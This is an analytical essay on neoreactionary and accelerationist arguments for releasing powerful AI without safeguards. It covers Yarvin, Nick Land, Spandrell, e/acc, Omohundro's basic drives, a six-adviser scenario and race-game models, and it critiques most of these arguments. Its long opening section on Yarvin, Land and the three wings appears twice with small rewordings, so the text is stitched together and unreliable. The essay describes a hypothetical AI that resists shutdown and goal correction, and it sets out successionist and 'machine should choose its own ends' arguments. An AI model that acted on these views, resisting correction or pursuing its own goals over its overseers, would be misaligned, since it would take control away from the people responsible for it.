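# Neoreactionary and accelerationist arguments for building powerful AI without safeguards

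## Who the neoreactionaries and accelerationists are, and what they say about AI

Neoreaction, or NRx, is an online political current whose members reject democracy and egalitarianism. It began in 2007 with the blog of an American programmer, Curtis Yarvin. Accelerationism is the view that capitalist and technological change should speed up, and that people who try to steer or slow it are wasting their time or doing harm. Its best-known theorist is the British philosopher Nick Land, who later became a leading neoreactionary as well. In 2022 a younger group borrowed the word: effective accelerationists, or e/acc, want AI and other technology as fast as possible. (Some far-right terrorists who hope to hasten a social collapse also call themselves accelerationists. They play no part in the argument about AI.)

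Some neoreactionary and accelerationist writers hold that it is acceptable for a company or state to build a very powerful AI and switch it on without first making sure that it will do what people want. They would skip safeguards, meaning tests, containment, pauses, laws, and research on giving machines the goals their makers intend. They agree on little else. Land looks forward to a machine intelligence that outgrows humanity, while others think no machine could do this.

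### Yarvin and the state as a company

Yarvin wrote as Mencius Moldbug. MacDougald, in *The Darkness Before the Right*, calls him the closest thing neoreaction has to a founder and treats his book-length "Open Letter to Open-Minded Progressives" as the centre of the movement's canon. Two of his ideas bear on AI, though he developed neither with AI in mind.

One is "the Cathedral", Yarvin's name for the universities and the press taken together. He argues that they work like an established church. Professors and journalists converge on the same progressive doctrine without anyone giving orders, and governments follow it. The other is his replacement for democracy, a state that a chief executive runs like a company. Residents would have no vote but could leave. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote a 30,000-word rebuttal of neoreaction in its early days, recalls one version of the scheme in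 *What Ever Happened To Neoreaction?*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. In that version, the world would consist of small parcels, each with its own dictator, and competition would force the dictators to make their parcels pleasant. Alexander adds that Yarvin never explained what would happen if the dictators were evil.

A reader of Yarvin might easily apply this to AI. Somebody has to write and enforce safeguards, and the likely candidates are academics, officials and legislators, whom Yarvin regards as a self-serving priesthood. Someone who thinks a chief executive is the best available ruler will also see no reason for the head of an AI company to answer to a parliament. These views give the reader grounds to dismiss most of the people who might object to a given machine, but no evidence that the machine is safe. Yarvin also had ties to the technology industry. e-flux's *On the Unhappy Consciousness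 of Neoreactionaries* recounts that the investor Peter Thiel backed Yarvin's company Tlon, which built a personal cloud computing system.

### Land, from Warwick to Shanghai

Land taught philosophy at the University of Warwick from 1987 to 1998. In the 1990s he was a central figure in the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, a small group there that mixed French theory, computing, science fiction and dance music. His politics were then broadly on the left. In *On Nick Land*, Wark (2017) finds in the earliest work of those years a programme for a radical international socialism that would dissolve nations. By the mid-1990s Land believed instead that capital was dissolving everything fixed, including human beings, and he wanted this to continue.

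AI was already part of this. In one passage that Wark quotes, Land describes it as "a meta-scientific control system and an invader". In another, he imagines it as an alien that people treat as property and keep chained up in "Asimov-ROM", a reference to the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov, whose robots have built-in laws against harming humans. Land was therefore portraying safeguards as a slave's chains long before there was a neoreactionary movement or an AI powerful enough to be worth restraining.

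Accounts of his departure from Warwick differ, though both could be true. According to MacDougald, he resigned in 1998 to do more radical work with a few loyal graduate students, and later moved to Shanghai. The profile *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* gives a bleaker account that includes stimulants, a breakdown and the expectation of a computer apocalypse at the turn of the millennium.

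In Shanghai, Land took up Yarvin's blog. His 2012 essay, *The Dark Enlightenment*, runs to more than 27,000 words and includes the widely quoted claim that, for hardcore neoreactionaries, democracy "is not merely doomed, it is doom itself". As MacDougald explains the reasoning, politicians who face elections plan no further than the next one and compete by promising public money, so the state's share of the economy rises and seldom falls. On this view, free-market policy loses whenever voters have a say, so anyone who wants it has to get rid of the vote. Land therefore prefers rule by Yarvin's chief executive, and he ranks "exit", the right to leave, above "voice", the right to be heard. MacDougald doubts the factual claims, because authoritarian governments do not look more stable than democracies, and trends in top tax rates, executive pay and union membership do not suggest that policy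 only ever moves left.

Land's blog Xenosystems followed, in 2013 according to the publisher of *Xenosystems*, a book of selected posts. There Land combined neoreactionary politics with his older theme. As MacDougald explains it, Land sees capitalism as something that happens to people. A firm that declines to build a smarter machine loses to a firm that builds one, and smarter machines help to build still smarter ones. In Land's view, this process ends in an artificial intelligence whose arrival more or less means the death of the human species. Land also changes the meaning of "the Cathedral", which Yarvin used to explain why modern government is bad. Land uses it for the sum of all political efforts to hold this process back. On that definition, any AI safety law is the Cathedral's work, whoever drafts it and for whatever reason, so the claim that a law is the Cathedral's work cannot be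 refuted and is less informative than it sounds.

Readers of Land dispute how much of his later thought was there from the start. Wark declines to read the early essays as the beginnings of neoreaction, while MacDougald thinks that Land never gave up his picture of where capitalism ends. Both can be right, because Land kept that picture even as his politics changed completely.

### Three wings, of which one wants the machine

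In April 2013 Land remarked that a fellow blogger, who writes as Spandrell, seemed conflicted. Spandrell (2013) replied in *Conflict* that reactionaries think modern life destroys *asabiyyah*, an Arabic word for the solidarity that holds a group together, but disagree about what could restore it. The religious branch trusts in a common faith. The nationalist branch wants a state with one ethnic group, on the model of Finland or Japan, so that kinship creates solidarity. The capitalist branch expects solidarity to grow out of self-interest wherever the market works and the government is clever, as in Singapore. Spandrell placed himself among the nationalists and Land among the capitalists.

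Land adopted the scheme and called it a "Trichotomy" of theonomists (the religious), ethno-nationalists and techno-commercialists. Racism extends beyond the ethno-nationalists. MacDougald finds that even neoreactionaries who are not white supremacists tend towards a belief in heredity that easily becomes racist. Land has criticised white nationalism at length, but Prospect's *Nick Land the alt writer* reports that he accepts the label "alt-right", provided that "alt" means ironic.

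Machine intelligence divides the wings more sharply than any other subject. Spandrell is a useful source on the split because he was once closer to the capitalist camp and still felt the appeal of its case. He worries that if the very rich cannot get cheap labour, they will push for an AI singularity, the point at which machine progress escapes human control, and do without human labour altogether. He argues that people get goods either by producing something in exchange or by taking them, which includes the implicit threat that a hungry crowd might turn violent. Once machines do the work, most people will have nothing to exchange. Nor will they pose a threat, because no crowd can beat a modern army, and an automated army will not depend on the loyalty of soldiers. He calls the economist Robin Hanson's forecast of an economy run by "ems", software copies of human minds, "positively apocalyptic".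 He wonders whether capitalism will build Skynet, the murderous computer of the *Terminator* films, be destroyed by it, and leave the earth to the Mormons, the Amish and the Haredim.

Land answered a narrower point in the comments. Spandrell had written that politics ultimately comes down to who has the bigger guns, and Land replied that "bigger guns come out of capitalism". This addresses who would win, but not what would happen to people with nothing to sell. I doubt anyone in the techno-commercial wing could answer that concern, because they don't regard those people's fate as an objection.

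## Who the neoreactionaries and accelerationists are, and what they say about AI

Neoreaction, or NRx, is an online political current whose members reject democracy and egalitarianism. It began in 2007 with the blog of an American programmer, Curtis Yarvin. Accelerationism is the view that capitalist and technological change should speed up, and that people who try to steer or slow it are wasting their time or doing harm. Its best-known theorist is the British philosopher Nick Land, who later became a leading neoreactionary as well. In 2022 a younger group borrowed the word: effective accelerationists, or e/acc, want AI and other technology as fast as possible. (Some far-right terrorists who hope to hasten a social collapse also call themselves accelerationists. They play no part in the argument about AI.)

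Some writers in these circles think it is acceptable for a company or state to build a very powerful AI and switch it on without first making sure that it will do what people want. They would skip safeguards, meaning tests, containment, pauses, laws, and research on giving machines the goals their makers intend. They agree on little else, since Land looks forward to a machine intelligence that outgrows humanity, while others who also reject safeguards think no machine could outgrow us.

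### Yarvin and the state as a company

Yarvin wrote under the name Mencius Moldbug. In *The Darkness Before the Right*, MacDougald calls him the closest thing neoreaction has to a founder and treats his book-length "Open Letter to Open-Minded Progressives" as the movement's central text. Two of his ideas bear on AI, though he framed both as ideas about government.

Yarvin calls the universities and the press, taken together, "the Cathedral". He says they work like an established church. Nobody gives orders, yet professors and journalists converge on the same progressive doctrine, and governments follow it. He would replace democracy with a state that a chief executive runs like a company. Residents could leave but not vote. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote a 30,000-word rebuttal of neoreaction in its early days, recalls one version of the scheme in *What Ever Happened To Neoreaction?*,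 on his blog Astral Codex Ten. In that version, the world would consist of small parcels, each with its own dictator, and competition would force the dictators to make their parcels pleasant. Alexander adds that Yarvin never explained what would happen if the dictators were evil.

A reader of Yarvin might easily apply this to AI. Academics, officials and legislators would probably write and enforce any safeguards, and he regards them as a priesthood. Somebody who thinks a chief executive is the best available ruler will also not see why the head of an AI company should answer to a parliament. These arguments dismiss most of the people who might object to a given machine, but they don't show that it is safe. Yarvin also worked in the technology industry. e-flux's *On the Unhappy Consciousness of Neoreactionaries* recounts that the investor Peter Thiel backed his company Tlon, which built a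 system of personal cloud computing.

### Land, from Warwick to Shanghai

Land taught philosophy at the University of Warwick from 1987 to 1998. In the 1990s he was a central figure in the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, a small group there that mixed French theory, computing, science fiction and dance music. His politics were then more or less on the left. In *On Nick Land*, Wark (2017) finds a programme in his earliest essays for a radical international socialism that would dissolve nations. By the 1990s Land saw capital, rather than socialism, as the dissolving force. He thought it was breaking down everything fixed, including human beings, and he wanted that to continue.

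AI already had a part in this. In one passage that Wark quotes, Land describes it as "a meta-scientific control system and an invader". In another, he imagines it as an alien that people treat as property and keep chained up in "Asimov-ROM", a reference to the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov, whose robots have built-in laws against harming humans. Land was thus depicting safeguards as a slave's chains long before there was a neoreactionary movement or any AI powerful enough to need them.

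Accounts of his departure from Warwick differ, though they could both be true. According to MacDougald, he resigned in 1998 to do more radical work with a few loyal graduate students, then left England for Shanghai. The profile *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* gives a bleaker account involving stimulants, a breakdown and the expectation of a computer apocalypse at the turn of the millennium.

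Land next turned to Yarvin's blog, the subject of his 2012 essay *The Dark Enlightenment*, which runs to more than 27,000 words. Journalists often quote its line that, for hardcore neoreactionaries, democracy "is not merely doomed, it is doom itself". As MacDougald explains the reasoning, elected politicians plan only as far as the next election and compete by promising public money, so the state's role in the economy grows and seldom shrinks. On this view, free-market policy loses whenever voters have a say, so its supporters have to get rid of the vote. Land therefore prefers Yarvin's chief executive, and he ranks "exit", the right to leave, above "voice", the right to take part in decisions. MacDougald doubts the factual claims, since authoritarian governments do not look more stable than democracies, and trends in top tax rates, executive pay and union membership do not suggest that politics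 moves only to the left.

Land then started the blog Xenosystems, a project that the publisher of *Xenosystems*, a book of selected posts, dates to 2013. In these years he combined neoreactionary politics with his older ideas about capitalism. As MacDougald explains it, Land sees capitalism as something that happens to people. A firm that declines to build a smarter machine loses to a firm that builds one, and smarter machines help to build still smarter ones, until the process produces an artificial intelligence whose arrival basically means the death of the species. Yarvin used the term "the Cathedral" to explain why modern government is bad, but Land uses it for the sum of all political efforts to hold this process back. By that definition, any AI safety law is the Cathedral's work, whoever drafts it and for whatever reason, so the claim that a particular law is the Cathedral's work cannot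 be refuted and is less informative than it sounds.

Writers disagree about how much of Land's later thought was there from the start. Wark declines to read the early essays as a first version of neoreaction, while MacDougald thinks Land never really abandoned his picture of where capitalism ends. They are talking about different things, since Land's politics changed almost completely while his picture of capitalism's end stayed the same.

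### Three wings, of which one wants the machine

In April 2013 Land remarked that a fellow blogger, who writes as Spandrell, seemed conflicted. Spandrell replied in *Conflict* (2013) that reactionaries think modern life destroys *asabiyyah*, an Arabic word for the solidarity that holds a group together, but disagree about what could restore it. The religious branch relies on a common faith. The nationalist branch wants a state with one ethnic group, like Finland or Japan, so that kinship creates solidarity. The capitalist branch expects solidarity to grow out of self-interest wherever the market works properly, with some help from a clever government, as in Singapore. Spandrell placed himself among the nationalists and Land among the capitalists.

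Land adopted the scheme and spoke of a "Trichotomy" of theonomists (the religious), ethno-nationalists and techno-commercialists. MacDougald finds that even neoreactionaries who are not white supremacists lean towards a belief in heredity that easily becomes racism. Land has criticised white nationalism on his blog, but Prospect's *Nick Land the alt writer* reports that he identifies with the term "alt-right" and has also said that "alt" means ironic.

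The wings disagree sharply about machine intelligence. Spandrell, who had once been closer to the capitalist camp and still felt the pull of its case, worries that if the very rich cannot get cheap labour, they will push for an AI singularity, the point at which humans can no longer predict or control machine progress, and employ nobody. He argues that people get goods either by producing something in exchange or by taking them, and taking includes the implicit threat of violence from a crowd with nothing. Once machines do the work, most people have nothing to exchange. Their threat of violence also fails, in his view, because no uprising can beat a modern state that is willing to fight back, and nobody knows how long armies will still need loyal soldiers. He calls the economist Robin Hanson's theory of "ems", software copies of human minds that would do the work, "positively apocalyptic".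 He wonders whether capitalism will build Skynet, the murderous computer of the *Terminator* films, be destroyed by it, and leave the world to the Mormons, the Amish and the Haredim.

Land replied in the comments to a narrower point, Spandrell's claim that everything ultimately comes down to who has the bigger guns. Land wrote that "bigger guns come out of capitalism", which addresses who wins but not what happens to people with nothing left to sell. He does not count their fate as an objection.

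The religious wing has even less reason to want a superhuman machine, since its members want an order based on God and the past. Land knew that his own position would not appeal to either wing. In "IQ Shredders", a post about how rich cities attract clever people and leave them with few children, he considers a hard-core capitalist solution, which is to turn the human species into robotic capital that breeds its own intelligence, and he expects reactionaries to dislike it.

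"Rift Markers", another Xenosystems post, makes the break between reactionaries and techno-commercialists explicit. Reactionaries want a stable order, think history moves in cycles, and belong to a people and a faith. Techno-commercialists are cosmopolitan individualists who want competition that pulls orders apart, think history runs in a line to the singularity, and hope to summon a machine god. The post concludes that techno-commercialists are not reactionaries but classical liberals of an English type, and that the two camps should separate and begin plotting against each other. Land nevertheless went on writing as a neoreactionary.

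All this supports what Alexander concluded ten years after his rebuttal: neoreaction and Land's accelerationism mixed "for social reasons" and were not naturally compatible. He estimates that the whole movement was a few hundred very online people, and two doctrines could easily mix in a group that small. However, they did share an enemy. Monarchists who blame the Cathedral for the decline of the West and accelerationists who blame it for slowing technological progress can attack the same universities and regulators for years without noticing that they want opposite things.

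### Effective accelerationism

The e/acc movement began in May 2022, when someone using the name Beff Jezos announced it on Twitter. *Forbes* later identified him as the physicist Guillaume Verdon. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* names another pseudonymous founder, Bayeslord, and identifies the movement's two chief adversaries as AI safety and effective altruism, the philanthropic movement whose name "e/acc" puns on. Verdon has admitted that the first announcement was partly a joke, but well-known investors, including the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, took up the movement.

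Effective accelerationism (e/acc) draws on Land's ideas selectively. According to Alexander, it keeps the glamour of the word "accelerationism", drops the racial theories and avoids directly addressing the idea of robots killing everybody. It is not a monarchist movement. The New Atlantis reports that effective accelerationists split about evenly between left and right in an informal Twitter poll, though such a poll is weak evidence.

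They do not reject every safeguard either. Bayeslord has complained about people who claim that e/acc is against alignment work, and answered that "reliability engineering is valuable work". Both founders resist letting fear guide technology. So they don't object to a laboratory testing its own product to make it better, but they do oppose the open letter of March 2023, in which over a thousand people called for a pause of at least six months on systems stronger than GPT-4. Land's objection is much more fundamental, because he doubts that anybody should, or could, make such systems serve human purposes.

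### The terms of the argument

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers, or humanity, want. It can fail because the makers ask for the wrong thing, or because they ask for the right thing but the system learns to pursue something else that looked the same during training.

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The route usually proposed is an intelligence explosion, an idea the mathematician I. J. Good put forward in 1965. Designing machines is itself an intellectual task, so a machine that does it better than people can design a better machine, which can then design a better one again. Whether this leads to an explosion depends on how long each round takes. If the first round takes twelve months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, any number of rounds will fit within twenty-four months, since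 12 + 6 + 3 + … never exceeds 24. If each round is harder than the last and takes longer, progress slows. MacDougald makes the same point in physical terms, saying that feedback loops of this kind often burn out once they have used up whatever fed them.

The orthogonality thesis, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom formulates it, is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any final goal. His standard example is the paperclip maximiser, a superintelligence whose only aim is to produce as many paperclips as possible. It might understand human ethics better than any philosopher and still have no reason to act on it, because doing so would not produce paperclips. The thesis implies that even a very intelligent machine would not necessarily be good, but not that anyone will build a paperclip maximiser or that badly aimed systems are common.

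Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued in 2008 that certain aims, which he called basic drives, are useful for nearly any final goal. The paperclip maximiser has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, because it can't make paperclips once it is off. It has a reason to acquire steel, money and computing power, because they let it make more. It also has a reason to stop its makers from correcting its goal, because it would make fewer paperclips afterwards. Combined with orthogonality, these drives imply a system that need not be kind and that resists correction, without any malice. This is mostly what people have in mind when they want safeguards in place before such a system is switched on. Land accepts that AI would have these drives but rejects orthogonality.

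### Six reasons to switch it on

Suppose a laboratory has just trained a system that is better than its staff at designing AI. Nobody knows how the system behaves without supervision. The safety team asks for six months of tests, and the directors have to decide tonight. Six advisers could tell them to go ahead, each for a different reason.

One adviser tells the laboratory that intelligence should set its own goals. In this adviser's view, more intelligence is good in itself, and any goal the laboratory fixes in advance is a less intelligent mind's guess. The six months of testing would be spent finding ways to restrain the system, so the adviser wants it turned on without them, especially if the tests would work perfectly. This argument comes mainly from Land.

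The next argument is that restraint is futile because if this laboratory waits, a rival in another country will not. MacDougald reports that Land compared such restraint to the Lateran Council's attempt in 1139 to ban the use of crossbows against Christians. Even if abstaining is useless, that alone does not give the directors a reason to build. They need a further reason, such as the profit they would forgo or the belief that their own machine will be less bad than the rival's.

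Successionism is the view that it is acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity. A successionist adviser can accept everything the safety team fears and still oppose testing the machine. It may displace people, the adviser can say, but children displace their parents and nobody makes them pass a test first. This argument depends on the comparison with children, so a successionist has to explain why this particular machine would be a worthy heir and the paperclip maximiser would not. It is hard to see how the directors could tell which they had without testing it.

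A calmer adviser sees no danger and thinks the tests would waste six months. This adviser argues that the system is a program, that it wants nothing, and that being clever on a server is very different from having power over the world. Yarvin is the best-known neoreactionary who argues roughly this.

The fifth adviser argues that if the machine can speed up medicine, people it would have saved will die during the six-month delay. Whether to wait depends on how many people would die because of each month of delay and how far the tests would lower the chance of a disaster. With different estimates, the same reasoning should lead the adviser to tell the directors to wait.

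Finally, someone warns them that safeguards concentrate power. To make laboratories wait, an authority must be able to inspect them and stop them from proceeding, and whoever controls that authority controls the most powerful technology there is. This argument has force once the six-month wait is compulsory, but it proves little in the example as it stands, because a laboratory that runs its own tests gives no power to anyone else.

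The advisers differ over facts as well as values, and their disagreements are easiest to see side by side.

| Reason to go ahead | Can people hold the system back? | Might it act against people? | Does human welfare decide the matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence should set its own goals | Perhaps, and they should not | Yes | No |
| Restraint is futile | No | Possibly | It makes no difference |
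| Machines should succeed us | Perhaps, and they should not | Yes | Not by itself |
| There is no danger | Yes, for no benefit | No | Yes |
| Delay costs lives | Yes, and people die of it | Possibly, but delay is worse | Yes |
| Safeguards concentrate power | Yes, and that creates a master | Less than the master would | Yes |

Some of these arguments contradict each other. If AI is a program with no goals of its own, it cannot discover better goals than ours, and it would be a poor successor to humanity. People who welcome humanity's replacement also cannot consistently argue on behalf of patients who will die in the next six months, unless the machines that replace us turn out to be generous, and a machine free to choose its own goals might not choose medicine.

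The claim that restraint is futile is the hardest to reconcile with the other arguments. If nobody can delay AI, then delay has no victims and no regulator can become a tyrant by stopping it. One way to reconcile them is to say that laws might hold back small and law-abiding firms while governments and the largest companies continue in private. Restraint would then be possible but uneven, which is a reasonable concern but a much weaker claim than that nothing can stop AI.

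Other combinations are reasonably consistent. Someone can believe that AI is harmless, that it will save lives and that its would-be regulators want power, and much of e/acc sounds like that. Land's own beliefs are darker. He holds that the machine will choose its own ends, that nobody can prevent it, and that humanity has no claim to outlast the machine. So an objection to one set of beliefs may not affect the other. Proof that a system is dangerous would badly weaken the case of the adviser who sees no danger, but it would fit what Land has been writing since the 1990s.

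Even Land's claims are not fully consistent with each other. MacDougald describes Land's project as an effort to keep people from dismantling capitalism before it reaches its end point. If people cannot stop capitalism, that effort is unnecessary. Land can reply that politics slows the process without ever halting it, but then safeguards do give people more time, and the directors must again ask what they could find out in six months.

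## The argument that capitalism is an intelligence nobody can restrain

Land's belief that nobody can stop the development of powerful AI rests on a theory of capitalism that he first set out in the early 1990s. He thinks capitalism is already an artificial intelligence, spread across markets, companies and computers, and that whoever tries to restrain it loses to someone who doesn't. Many people who have never read Land make the same argument about competition, usually in the form "if we don't build it, China will". Land needs the stranger claim, that capitalism is itself an intelligence, to get from an ordinary worry about competition to the conclusion that the outcome is inevitable.

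### Capital as artificial intelligence

Land (1993), in *Machinic Desire*, drew on the French writers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari, who described desire as something that flows through people and machines alike, and capital as a force that breaks up territories and customs. Land gave these ideas a science-fiction form, describing the history of capitalism as "an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligent space". Land has long believed that "capitalism is AI", according to d'Ancona in *Nick Land the dark magus of AI*.

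d'Ancona calls the view of time behind this near-mystical. There is a sober way to read it, though. Investors pay now for what they expect later. If enough of them expect thinking machines, they will fund chip factories, power stations and research, and the machines will arrive partly because people expected them. Nothing travels backwards in time, because the forecast exists in the present. Land writes something close to this in *Teleoplexy*, an essay from 2014 that Mackay and Avanessian published in their anthology *#ACCELERATE#*. He observes there that the price of an asset already contains a forecast, so values that exist only as probabilities can direct what people build today.

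Land's 1994 essay *Meltdown* describes capitalism as a process that feeds on itself, formed when Renaissance calculation and ocean navigation combined with trade. In this account, social order crumbles and markets "learn to manufacture intelligence" while politicians try to gain control. Land gives people only a temporary part in the process, writing that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future" and that capital keeps its human characteristics only while it is underdeveloped.

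Land was not the first to think this way. In their introduction, Mackay and Avanessian trace the idea to Karl Marx, who wrote that in a mechanised factory the worker stops using a tool and becomes part of the machine. They also cite the novelist Samuel Butler, whose work suggests to them that people may be mere pollinators of a machine civilisation. In the 1970s the French Marxist Jacques Camatte decided that capital had become entirely independent of human will. He concluded that people should leave the industrial world behind, and anarchists who reject civilisation adopted his ideas. Camatte's diagnosis was very close to Land's but led him to the opposite advice, so Land needs more than the diagnosis to support his own conclusion.

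Land relies on economists for the idea that a market can think. In *A Conversation with Nick Land (Part 2)*, he tells Lê that Friedrich Hayek is the economist whose instincts he shares. In Hayek's best-known example, a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less of it, although hardly any of them know about the mine. A planner would need an enormous amount of information to get the same result. In *Teleoplexy*, Land extends the idea to computers. He imagines a largely automated price system that discovers which prices would speed up its own growth, and directs money into automation, self-replication and self-improvement until an intelligence explosion follows.

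### Positive feedback and the human security system

A thermostat is the standard example of negative feedback. It turns the heating down when a room gets too warm and up when it gets too cold, so the temperature stays near a set point. In positive feedback, an effect strengthens its own cause. When a microphone is in front of its own loudspeaker, it picks up even the faintest hum and the loudspeaker plays it back louder, over and over, until it becomes a howl. Land thinks modern capitalism is basically positive feedback of this kind, in which money buys machines, the machines make money, and some of that money buys better machines.

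Suppose a hundred machines can build ten more in a year, and the new machines then build at the same rate. The stock doubles in a little over seven years. If taxes, strikes and safety rules absorb half of the growth, the growth rate falls from 10 to 5 per cent a year and doubling takes about fourteen years. If they absorb all of it, the stock stays at a hundred. Whether the stock grows, and how fast, depends on how much of the growth these restraints absorb, and nobody can work that out just from knowing that the feedback is positive.

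Land calls this damping the Human Security System. In *Meltdown* it includes governments at every scale, and he describes politics as police work in the service of a paranoid ideal of self-sufficiency. Its agents include the "Turing cops", borrowed from William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer*, where they prevent AIs from making themselves smarter. A government institute for AI safety would fit this description well. In a joint essay, Land and his Warwick colleague Sadie Plant blame the mathematician Norbert Wiener for treating positive feedback as a threat, and so founding a science of stability that shuts out the future.

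The name is loaded, since it makes ordinary regulators sound like secret police. In *Teleoplexy* Land is calmer about the same institutions. He grants that explosions are dangerous and hardly ever last, and he predicts that the usual practical business of modern civilisation will be "the controlled explosion, commonly translated as governance, or regulation". Control can also make an explosive process last, as it does in a car engine, which can run for twenty years.

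### When the tool becomes the purpose

A shoe company buys a computer to sell more shoes. Its rivals do the same, so it has to spend each year's profit on better software just to keep up. Eventually, one might fairly say that the company sells shoes in order to buy computers.

Land calls this means-ends reversal, and in *Teleoplexy* he treats it as the essence of modern history. In his account, people built the means of production to serve their needs, and the means then became the end. He defends this reversal in "Monkey Business", a Xenosystems post. Michael Anissimov, a neoreactionary who had once worked at an AI safety institute, had insisted that the economy must serve something beyond itself. Land replied that modernity is exactly the opposite, and that resisting it means arguing for keeping the world stupid. By "monkey business" he means the contests for mates and status that evolution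 left us with. He argues that people help capitalism because it looks like a better way to compete in them.

Lê argues, more clearly than Land does, that competition forces producers to spend the vast bulk of their profits on better means of production instead of their own pleasures, and that prices and profits then show which improvements were genuine. Lê thinks this is a condition of any goal-directed action, and that politics therefore cannot threaten it.

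The statement about profits is too strong. American households consume about two-thirds of what their country produces, and in the 2010s large American companies paid out most of their profits to shareholders. AI companies behave much more as Lê describes. Land replies that consumption is the bait that keeps the apes at work. But if reinvesting profits and spending them on consumption both confirm the theory, it can't be used to predict which will happen.

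### The argument in four steps

Land never numbers his premises. Put in order, they come to this:

1. Markets process information, and they use the results to improve their own means of doing so.
2. Competition removes any company or state that gives up an advantage for the sake of some other value.
3. So when someone restrains the process, either the restraint fails or the work moves elsewhere.
4. So safeguards are futile.

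None of the four steps implies that the outcome is good. A person could accept them all and be horrified, as Camatte was. Land needs a further premise to show that the outcome is good, which he calls the will-to-think. It is the view that more intelligence is worth having whatever the consequences.

### What a market can and cannot calculate

Accepting that prices carry information doesn't require believing in a hidden mind. In *Teleoplexy*, Land says that the purpose he sees in capitalism is indistinguishable from what biologists call teleonomy, the appearance of purpose that natural selection gives to an eye or a wing. Markets could produce a superintelligence without anyone planning it, just as evolution produced eyes.

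However, markets are much worse at calculating some things than others. A company can lose no more than it owns, so if it runs a one-in-ten risk of an accident that would do a thousand times its value in damage, it faces only a one-in-ten risk of bankruptcy. Legislators require drivers to carry insurance because they noticed a smaller version of this problem with cars. Safeguards on AI are meant for the risks that prices leave out, so a well-functioning market is no evidence that anyone has weighed those risks. Land could correctly reply that this is a defect only by human standards, but he would then be conceding that the intelligence he describes does not protect human interests.

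e-flux's *Escape Velocities* doubted the first premise for another reason. It argued that capitalism had stopped producing shocks from the future and now offered marginally better gadgets, while politics stood still. This was a fair complaint in the early 2010s, and it has aged badly, since the gadgets turned out to include language models.

Land's schedule has not held up either. *Meltdown* lists the thresholds on the way to the singularity as 1500, 1756, 1884, 1948, 1980, 1996, 2004, 2008, 2010 and 2011. Each gap is half as long as the one before, so the series converges on 2012. The essay is delirious in style, and its dates shouldn't be read too strictly. But if Land explains the delay by saying that the Human Security System slowed the process, then that system works better than he says.

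### A race between two developers

Whether competition punishes restraint depends on the payoffs, and a small example is enough to see how. Two companies, Alder and Birch, have each built a powerful AI and can either test it for six months or release it now. The market is worth 100. If they release at the same time, they get 50 each. If only one of them rushes, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. Each untested machine also brings a 10 per cent risk of an accident that would cost both companies 100, so it lowers the expected earnings of both by 10. Alder's result comes first in each box:

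| | Birch tests | Birch rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder tests** | 50, 50 | 10, 70 |
| **Alder rushes** | 70, 10 | 30, 30 |

Alder does better by rushing whether Birch tests (70 rather than 50) or rushes (30 rather than 10). Birch is in the same position. Both therefore rush and get 30, although each would have got 50 if both had tested. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Land's second premise describes it well, and the directors of both companies might sincerely regret what they are doing.

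Rushing brings a company 30 more in sales whatever the other company does and costs it 10 in extra risk, so rushing is worth 20. Anything that removes that gain ends the race, so a regulator can end it by fining companies that skip the tests, provided the expected fine is above 20. If inspectors catch half the offenders, the fine has to be above 40. If they catch one in ten, it has to be above 200, which is twice the value of the whole market and more than either company could pay. An agreement between the two companies therefore depends much more on inspection than on large fines.

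The companies might also keep testing without a regulator if they expect to face the same choice again. If each tests only as long as the other does, a company that stops gains 20 once, then loses 20 in every later round, because both get 30 instead of 50. It should therefore keep testing if it expects at least one more round. Ordinary industries often work like this. A race to superintelligence might not, because the winner could be strong enough to prevent another round.

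Fear can also end the race. If an accident would cost each company more than 300, the extra risk outweighs the extra sales, and each should test even if the other doesn't. Directors who believed that an untested machine might kill them and their families would put the loss above that figure. But a director who believes the risk is 1 per cent instead of 10 will still rush if an accident would cost 300, and with twenty companies in the race instead of two, at least one is likely to have a director like that.

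### Moloch and Gnon

Scott Alexander's essay "Meditations on Moloch" (2014) accepts much of Land's diagnosis. It gives the example of a lake with a thousand fish farms. Each would earn $1,000 a month, but waste from each farm costs every farm $1 a month, which wipes out all the profits. A filter costs $300 a month, and if everyone runs one, everyone earns $700. Then one owner switches his filter off and earns $999, while the others drop to $699. The other owners switch theirs off too, until nobody earns anything. Alexander calls the general pattern Moloch, after the devouring god in Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl". He argues that when competition is intense enough, people who sacrifice something they value for an advantage will beat those who don't, and that the advantage disappears once everyone has made the same sacrifice.

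He thinks several things have held Moloch off so far. Spare resources have let people be inefficient. Bodies have limits, so even a cruel employer has to let workers sleep. Companies need human customers and staff, so they have to offer people something. People can also coordinate, for example through governments. Machines that work without sleep and trade with each other would remove most of these protections, and coordination would have to hold Moloch off almost alone.

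Some neoreactionaries had reached a similar point and did not want to surrender either. They use the name Gnon, a reversed acronym for "Nature or Nature's God", for the impersonal forces that decide what survives. "Capturing Gnon", by the blogger Nyan Sandwich, argues that these forces made us and will work against us when conditions change, so civilisation should capture them. He wants a strong, hierarchical state that keeps the useful part of the economy contained and plans for a controlled singularity. He thinks this state could be a walled garden and need not cover the world.

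Alexander replies that a walled garden can't control what happens outside it. The gardeners may ban dangerous research and restrain their own economy, but people outside the wall won't, and eventually a foreign army, company or AI will arrive. Land would make the same objection, but Alexander draws the opposite conclusion from it. He expects an intelligence explosion to put one system so far ahead that it can suppress every competitor, and writes that "we are going to lift something to Heaven". If that system cares about people, he argues, it can permanently end the destructive competition.

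On this view, alignment matters more than anything else, so someone who accepts nearly all of Land's account of competition can still strongly favor safeguards. A serious problem is that Alexander's escape from the race could easily speed it up. A company has a strong reason to rush if it believes that the first superintelligence will settle everything and that no other builder is as trustworthy.

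### How hard competition presses

Land states the second premise most harshly in "Hell-Baked", another Xenosystems post. He argues that Darwinian selection applies to humans without limit, that carnage produced everything we value, including intelligence, and that mercy only relaxes the pressure temporarily. He means this to apply to economies as well as animals.

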